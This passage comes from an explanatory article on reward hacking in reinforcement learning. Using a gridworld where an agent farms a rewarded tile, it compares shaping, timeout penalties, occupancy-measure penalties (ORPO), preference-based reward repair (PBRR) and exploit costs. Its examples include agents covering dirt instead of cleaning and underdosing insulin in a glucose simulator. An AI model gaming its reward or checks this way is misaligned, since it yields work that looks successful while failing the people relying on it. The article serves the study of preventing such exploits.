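Rewarding the agent only on its first visit to the tile removes the incentive to return, but the state must then record whether the agent has collected the reward, which doubles the number of states. Ten tiles that can be collected in any order multiply the number of states by 1,024. If the order is fixed, the state only needs a count of the tiles collected, as in one of the grids Ng and colleagues used, where the agent had to collect four flags in sequence.

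An agent without the record can't tell whether the tile has already given its reward. Suppose it has learned to cross the tile and finish, so all its recent entries from (1,3) have earned the reward. After it has tried stepping back a few times, its table at γ = 0.99 lists that move at 10.6 and stepping down at 9.8, because the estimate for stepping back includes a second reward. The agent steps back, returns to the tile and gets nothing. Stepping back keeps the higher estimate until fewer than about one in five of these entries earn the reward, and the estimate recovers once the agent goes straight to the goal again.

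A once-only tile can also draw an agent off its route. If the tile were in the corner at (1,5), crossing it would lengthen the trip from six steps to eight. At γ = 0.99, the agent would take the detour because it would be worth 10.3, compared with 9.5 for the shorter route. With a potential on the tile instead, the detour would be worth only 9.3, less than the shorter route.

**A step cost** of 1 cancels the tile's reward, so staying there earns nothing, and the tile becomes the only cell where the agent can stop losing reward. If the goal were ten or more steps away, an agent with γ = 0.99 would do better to stay on the tile than to walk to the goal. A learner can also settle on the tile before it has found the goal. If its table starts at zero, the entry for staying remains at 0, while the entries for moves to ordinary cells soon fall below it. With a cost slightly above 1, staying on the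 tile loses reward too. But the higher the cost, the more an agent gains from ending the episode in any way it can, as the language models that walked into the water did.

**A timeout penalty** has to outweigh everything the agent could collect before the limit. With 50 steps left and no discounting, it must exceed 40 to deter an agent that can't observe the time step and always takes the same action on the tile. Discounting raises the required penalty because the penalty comes last. At γ = 0.99, it must exceed about 49 with 50 steps left and about 13,500 with 500 steps left.

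Even a sufficient penalty only stops the agent from staying on the tile until the timeout. If it leaves the tile with a probability of one in ten at each step, it earns about 18.6 on average under a penalty of 41 without discounting, nearly twice what it gets for finishing at once. A time-aware agent can farm the tile and then finish before the timeout, which avoids the penalty. The penalty also applies to agents that tried to reach the goal and got lost. If the grid contained a pit that ended the episode with no reward, a lost agent would score 41 more by jumping in than by timing out.

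### If the designer already knows the way

In theory, the best potential is the optimal value of each state. A designer who knew those values could read off the best move in every cell and would not need to train an agent. This suggests that shaping is safe only for designers who have little need for it, and that a designer with a good potential could do without the proxy altogether.

The designer set the tile's potential to 1 without such knowledge, based on an existing belief that the tile lay on the way to the goal. If the belief is wrong, the agent may learn more slowly, but its best policy stays the same. In their grid tests, Ng and colleagues set each cell's potential to an estimate of its value, based on the number of moves to the goal and allowing for moves that failed. They also tried a potential half that size. Cipollone and colleagues get their potential from a simplified model,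 for instance one that shows which rooms connect but not how to move through them.

The navigation study gives the objection some support. The potential that helped came from a full map of the obstacles, and a program with that map could have calculated the route directly. The straight-line potential needed less knowledge and didn't help. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the map only in training. The finished agent had to find its way using only the few cells it could see, and a designer may want such an agent even when the simulator can provide a map. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, still describe choosing a potential as an open challenge.

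A potential can't replace a reward for the goal because, as Müller and Kudenko show, the incentive to finish has to come from the original reward. In the version of the grid where the goal gives no reward in training, a potential on the tile would stop the farming, but every policy would then have a return of 0, and the agent would have no more reason to reach the goal than to wander. A designer who rewarded the tile because they can't detect when the agent has reached the goal still needs some proxy.

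## Methods that keep a flawed proxy but limit its exploitation

A designer who has to keep a flawed proxy can limit the damage by penalising the agent for straying from ordinary behaviour or using known exploits, or by correcting the reward after seeing the behaviour it leads to.

### Staying near ordinary behaviour

A farming agent does something ordinary, standing on the tile, for far longer than usual. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's occupancy measure moves away from that of the base policy, the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy looked good. They measure the distance with the *chi-squared divergence*. If the base policy spends a share q of its time on some state and action, and the trained policy spends a share p, then

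χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The divergence is zero when the shares match. It grows quickly when the agent spends a lot of time on something the base policy rarely did.

In the record of 110 episodes, the agent is on the tile for 20 percent of its steps. Suppose training raises this to 95 percent, as it would if the agent stayed there for 38 of every 40 steps, and the agent divides its remaining time as before. Then

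χ² = 0.95²/0.2 + 0.05²/0.8 − 1 ≈ 3.5

The training objective is to maximise

J̃(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ̃ √(1 − r²)

Here J̃(π) is the policy's average proxy reward per step, σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The better the proxy fits ordinary behaviour, the smaller the penalty needs to be. This choice of λ comes from a lower bound on the true reward, their Theorem 5.1:

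(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃(base)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. Changing how the agent spends its time can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any larger gain in proxy reward must include some gain in true reward. The right side is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the right side scores at least zero and can't have lower true reward than the base policy.

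The running example shows the effect if the training reward for reaching the goal is 1 instead of 10. With a reward of 10 and an immediate restart after each episode, finishing would already give more reward per step than farming. Lowering it to 1 gives a correlation of 0.51, a σ̃ of 0.46 and a λ of 0.39. The table weights all steps equally and distinguishes only the tile, the goal and everywhere else, which is enough because the two rewards depend on nothing else.

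| Behaviour | Time on the tile | Proxy reward per step | √χ² | Proxy reward minus penalty | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the record | 20% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Always finish in seven steps, two of them on the tile | 29% | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.43 |
| Always take the designer's six-step route | 17% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Farm | 95% | 0.95 | 1.88 | 0.21 | 0 |

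Without the penalty, farming earns more than twice as much as any other behaviour in the table. With the penalty, farming comes last of the four, and repeating the record's successful episodes without getting lost comes first. The designer's route earns the most true reward, but the penalty puts it below the record. On that route the agent visits the tile less often than in the record, which lowers the proxy reward relative to the size of the change.

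Laidlaw and colleagues use an algorithm called ORPO to apply the penalty in environments too large for a table. In each round, it collects episodes from the current policy and the base policy and trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell their steps apart. The discriminator's output estimates the ratio p/q for each step. The algorithm then lowers the reward for steps with a high ratio, raises it for steps with a low one, and updates the policy with PPO. For the farming agent in the table, the reward for a step on the tile would fall from 1 to 0.21. A step elsewhere would earn 0.20 and entering the goal would earn 1.21, so the agent would gain by leaving the tile.

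#### Why a penalty on single actions can miss farming

Developers of language models commonly use a related penalty that compares the probabilities the two policies assign to each action, usually with a measure called *KL divergence*. It does not compare how often the policies visit each state.

Suppose a base policy repeatedly spends ten steps on the tile and then forty elsewhere, so it is on the tile 20 percent of the time. If it leaves at random, its probability of leaving is 0.1 at each step. To be on the tile 95 percent of the time, an agent would have to stay for an average of 760 steps per visit, which means leaving with a probability of about 0.0013. This raises its probability of staying at each step only from 90 to 99.9 percent. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over all steps, is about 0.10, but the divergence between their shares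 of time on and off the tile is 3.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no multiplier, however large, makes the action penalty safe in general. For any action penalty from a broad family that includes chi-squared and KL, they construct an environment where some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but lower on the true reward. That policy is twice as likely as the base policy to leave a good state for a bad one from which it can't return. At γ = 0.99, if its chance of leaving at each step is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, its discounted time in the good state falls by a third. Because they build the environment to suit the penalty, the theorem doesn't show that an action penalty fails in any particular grid.

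They also prefer chi-squared to KL because it penalises unusual behaviour more heavily. If the base policy were on the tile for 2 percent of its steps instead of 20 percent, a rise to 95 percent would give a chi-squared divergence of 44 instead of 3.5, and a KL divergence of 3.5 instead of 1.3. The square root in the objective removes much of this difference between the two divergences.

#### Results in the grid and four larger environments

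The next table gives median true rewards over five seeds. Both penalties use chi-squared divergence, and the occupancy penalty covers states and actions. The figures for traffic and blood glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
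| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not tested |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy in every environment. In the blood glucose environment, it closed about 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic environment it closed only about 11 percent. In the traffic environment, the action penalty did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty.

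The blood glucose simulator shows most clearly why a penalty should compare states as well as actions. Its proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less at each step. Each dose looks close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because each episode consists of one prompt and one response. In the language model experiment, the chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results than KL. Another language model preferred the responses from each of the five chi-squared runs to the base policy's 52 to 54 percent of the time, but it preferred those from one KL run only 12 percent of the time.

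The grid result needs careful interpretation because the base policy could already do the task. Laidlaw and colleagues made it by training an agent on the true reward and then adding a 10 percent chance of a random action. The penalised agent stayed near that policy, and much of what it had to do was drop the random moves without heading for the sprinkler. This may also explain why the penalised agent scored higher than the agent trained directly on the true reward.

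#### What the penalty requires

The designer needs a base policy they can run and an estimate of r. Estimating r requires knowing the true reward for a sample of the base policy's steps. In the running example, a designer who took r to be 0.9 instead of 0.51 would set λ at 0.20. Farming would then score 0.58 after the penalty, more than any other behaviour in the table.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't choose the coefficient this way. In the traffic environment, the best coefficient for the occupancy penalty gave a true reward of −1.15. With half that coefficient, some runs failed badly, and with a quarter of it, the median true reward was −54.35.

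The penalty also limits improvement. If the base policy never visits a state, q is zero there and visiting it makes the divergence infinite, so the agent can't use that state even if the best policy depends on it. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where a policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and true rewards, using only states and actions the base policy visits, but no policy can raise the lower bound above zero. In these environments, the agent does no worse than the base policy, but the method may not find the better policy.

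### Repairing the reward from comparisons

When the available base policy is poor, the designer has more reason to change the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction depends on the state, the action and the next state, so it can lower the reward for staying on the tile without changing the reward for walking across it. The idea is that a proxy may lead to a very bad policy even if it is wrong about only a few moves.

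Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair* or PBRR, repeats four steps.

1. Train an agent on the current repaired reward, which at the start is just the proxy.
2. Collect episodes from this agent and from a *reference policy*, such as a simple set of rules or an earlier agent.
3. Ask a judge which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit g again to all the answers so far, and return to the first step.

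Many corrections would fit the same answers. If the judge prefers a reference episode to a farming episode, the program could raise the reward for the first or lower it for the second. PBRR adds two terms to the usual loss to narrow the choice. One term keeps g near zero for both episodes in any pair the proxy already ranks correctly. The other keeps g near zero for the preferred episode when the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, so the correction mainly changes the reward of the rejected episode. Both terms have less influence as the proxy's ranking agrees with more of the judge's answers.

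In the tile grid with a 30-step timeout and no discounting, farming earns 28 and the designer's route earns 11. Suppose the reference policy takes that route and the judge prefers it to farming. If the correction applies only to staying on the tile, it must subtract at least 0.63 from each of the 27 stays to make farming earn less than the route. The next agent might then step on and off the tile, which still earns 14, and the judge would have to reject that behaviour in the following round.

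#### The tomato grid

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomato grid to make it harder. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each tomato, while the proxy also rewards being in the sprinkler cell. The best policy for the proxy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there, as the tile agent does with its tile. They trained the reference policy on a layout with only a few tomatoes, so it waters just three in the full grid.

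Each round compared each of 19 episodes from the agent with each of 19 from the reference policy, which gave 361 preferences. After two corrections, or 722 preferences, PBRR performed substantially better than all the rival methods in this grid. Among the larger environments, traffic also used 361 preferences per round, blood glucose used 1,521 and the pandemic used 6,241. PBRR beat the reference policy in all four environments. With nine seeds per method, it was significantly better than every rival in at least one round in every environment except traffic.

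One rival method, *Residual Reward Modeling* (RRM), also adds a learned correction to the proxy. It takes all its episodes from the agent it is training and collects preferences on the pairs of episodes for which its predictions are least certain. The first agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Episodes that watered more of those three were preferred, so RRM raised the reward for those tomatoes' cells. The next agent went to the same part of the grid and produced more episodes from there. The tomatoes in the top half never appeared in the comparisons, so collecting more preferences didn't help.

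Comparing the agent with the reference policy breaks this cycle but isn't enough. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the comparisons but used the ordinary loss, the program raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The agent then watered the same three tomatoes as the reference policy and ignored those on the right. PBRR instead lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour and leaves the proxy's reward for unexplored cells unchanged, so the agent still tries them.

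Another competing method learned the whole reward from preferences without using the proxy. After 1,800 preferences, it had learned to reward every step into a cell with a tomato, because episodes that visited more of these cells were repeatedly preferred. The agent trained on that reward stayed in a single tomato cell. An agent could therefore farm the learned reward too, even though the method didn't use the designer's flawed proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect this failure to the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe.

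#### Where the repair fails

In these experiments a program, rather than people, produced the preferences from the true reward, with some random error. It compared whole episodes in every environment except blood glucose, where it compared thirds of episodes. A person doing this would have to watch 100 steps of gridworld or 300 steps of traffic and judge the total. Performance in the gridworld fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues increased the noise in the preferences, so that a pair the program had ranked correctly 90 percent of the time was ranked correctly only 75 percent of the time.

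The method can also stop too early. In one of their examples, an agent makes a single choice between four states. After one correction, it moves to a better state than the reference policy's. From then on the proxy and the judge agree, so the loss discourages further changes, and the agent never tries the best state. For this method, they prove only that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, and they need strong assumptions to do so, including a judge who makes no mistakes. A version of PBRR that explores more has a stronger guarantee, but they didn't use it on the four benchmark environments because the calculation is intractable there.

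PBRR works best when the proxy's errors are rewards that are too high, like the tile's. When the proxy penalised three of the tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best performance but needed more preferences. PBRR did not come close when a randomly initialised network replaced the proxy. The repaired reward can remain exploitable. In the blood glucose simulator, performance got worse when new agents trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents used during the repair.

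### Charging for the exploit

If the designer knows how an agent will exploit the proxy, they can penalise that behaviour directly. Hilda Osei tests this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot in a 5×5 grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can vacuum up a patch, carry it to a bin and drop it there, or cover it with a rug. The proxy counts cells that look clean, while the true reward counts patches delivered to the bin.

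The robot can raise the proxy without a delivery by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never taking it to the bin. Osei charges a cost of 1 for each cover and 1 for dirt the robot is still carrying when the episode ends. It can carry only one patch at a time, so each patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or left in the robot. Over an episode, this gives an exact identity:

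gain in proxy = true reward + cost

The training reward is the gain in the proxy minus twice the cost, plus potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin. The table shows how the final agents performed.

| Measure | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The proxy doesn't distinguish the two agents. In a separate check on 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that covered the dirt averaged a proxy score of 24.0, and one that cleaned properly averaged 23.9. As in the boat race, the unwanted behaviour earns little or no extra proxy reward in total, but it is quicker and easier to find. Covering dirt differs from farming the reward tile because each patch can raise the score only once.

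#### How much of the improvement came from the cost

The two agents differed in more than the cost. The constrained agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstration episodes of honest cleaning, which the other agent did not have. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the constrained agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent trained on the proxy alone. This suggests that the cost can discourage covering, but that the agent needed the demonstrations to learn to deliver. Training an agent with the demonstrations but no cost would have helped separate the two effects. The results also come from a single layout, with one final test episode reported for each agent.

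Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Osei gives both agents a final proxy score of 23 but says one gained 2 during the episode and the other gained 3, which is impossible if they started from the same layout. The constrained agent has a cost of 1 and covered nothing, so by the definition of the cost it must have ended the episode still carrying dirt, yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment.

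Discounting may explain why the robot leaves some of the dirt it picks up undelivered. The robot gains 1 when it picks up a patch, but the penalty of 2 for not delivering it comes only on the last step. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 30 steps away counts for only 0.43 at pick-up. The robot still gains from picking up dirt it will never deliver if it does so 14 or more steps before the end. The network's input also doesn't include the number of steps left, so it can't take into account how close the penalty is.

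The identity also means that the cost contains the missing information about the true reward. Subtracting the cost once would give the true reward, and subtracting it twice gives the true reward minus the cost. Osei correctly points out that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but a designer who can detect every cover and every undelivered patch can work out the number of deliveries, and could have rewarded those.

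Osei also derives a guarantee for a stricter version that the experiments didn't test. If the program ends the episode or blocks further exploits once the cost reaches a limit K, the true reward is at least the gain in the proxy minus K. With K = 1, a gain of 3 would require at least two deliveries. The guarantee doesn't ensure any cleaning, since a robot that does nothing also satisfies it.

The equivalent penalty would be 1 for every step on the tile after the first. An agent that stays until a 30-step timeout would earn 28 and lose 27, leaving the same total as a tile that gives its reward only once. The penalty would also require the same extra entry in the agent's state. A designer who knows enough to write this penalty could instead make the tile give its reward only once.

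### What the designer has to know

The methods differ most in when the designer has to recognise the exploit.

| Method | What the designer supplies | When they must recognise the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty | A base policy that does the task fairly well and an estimate of r | Not at all |
| PBRR | An informative proxy, a reference policy and a judge who can compare episodes | When the judge sees it |
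| Cost for the exploit | A rule that detects every form of it | Before training |

If the tile's designer penalizes the agent only for standing still, the agent can still farm the tile by stepping on and off. Under the occupancy penalty in the running example, doing this until a 30-step timeout scores 0.19, below the 0.30 for the ordinary behaviour in the record, so the penalty discourages the exploit even if nobody anticipated it. With PBRR, an agent has to step on and off during training before the judge can reject the behaviour. This is harmless in a grid, but trying out an exploit might not be harmless when the agent controls a robot or treats a patient.

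The occupancy penalty needs a good base policy to be effective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on the unrepaired proxy with the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. PBRR did better, even though they used the true reward to choose the best type of penalty and coefficient. Their reference policy for the grid watered only three tomatoes, so an agent that stayed close to it had little chance of watering the rest. PBRR uses the reference policy only for contrast, and it performed about as well when they replaced that policy with a randomly initialised one. The test doesn't show which method would do better with a base policy as capable as the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' own grid.
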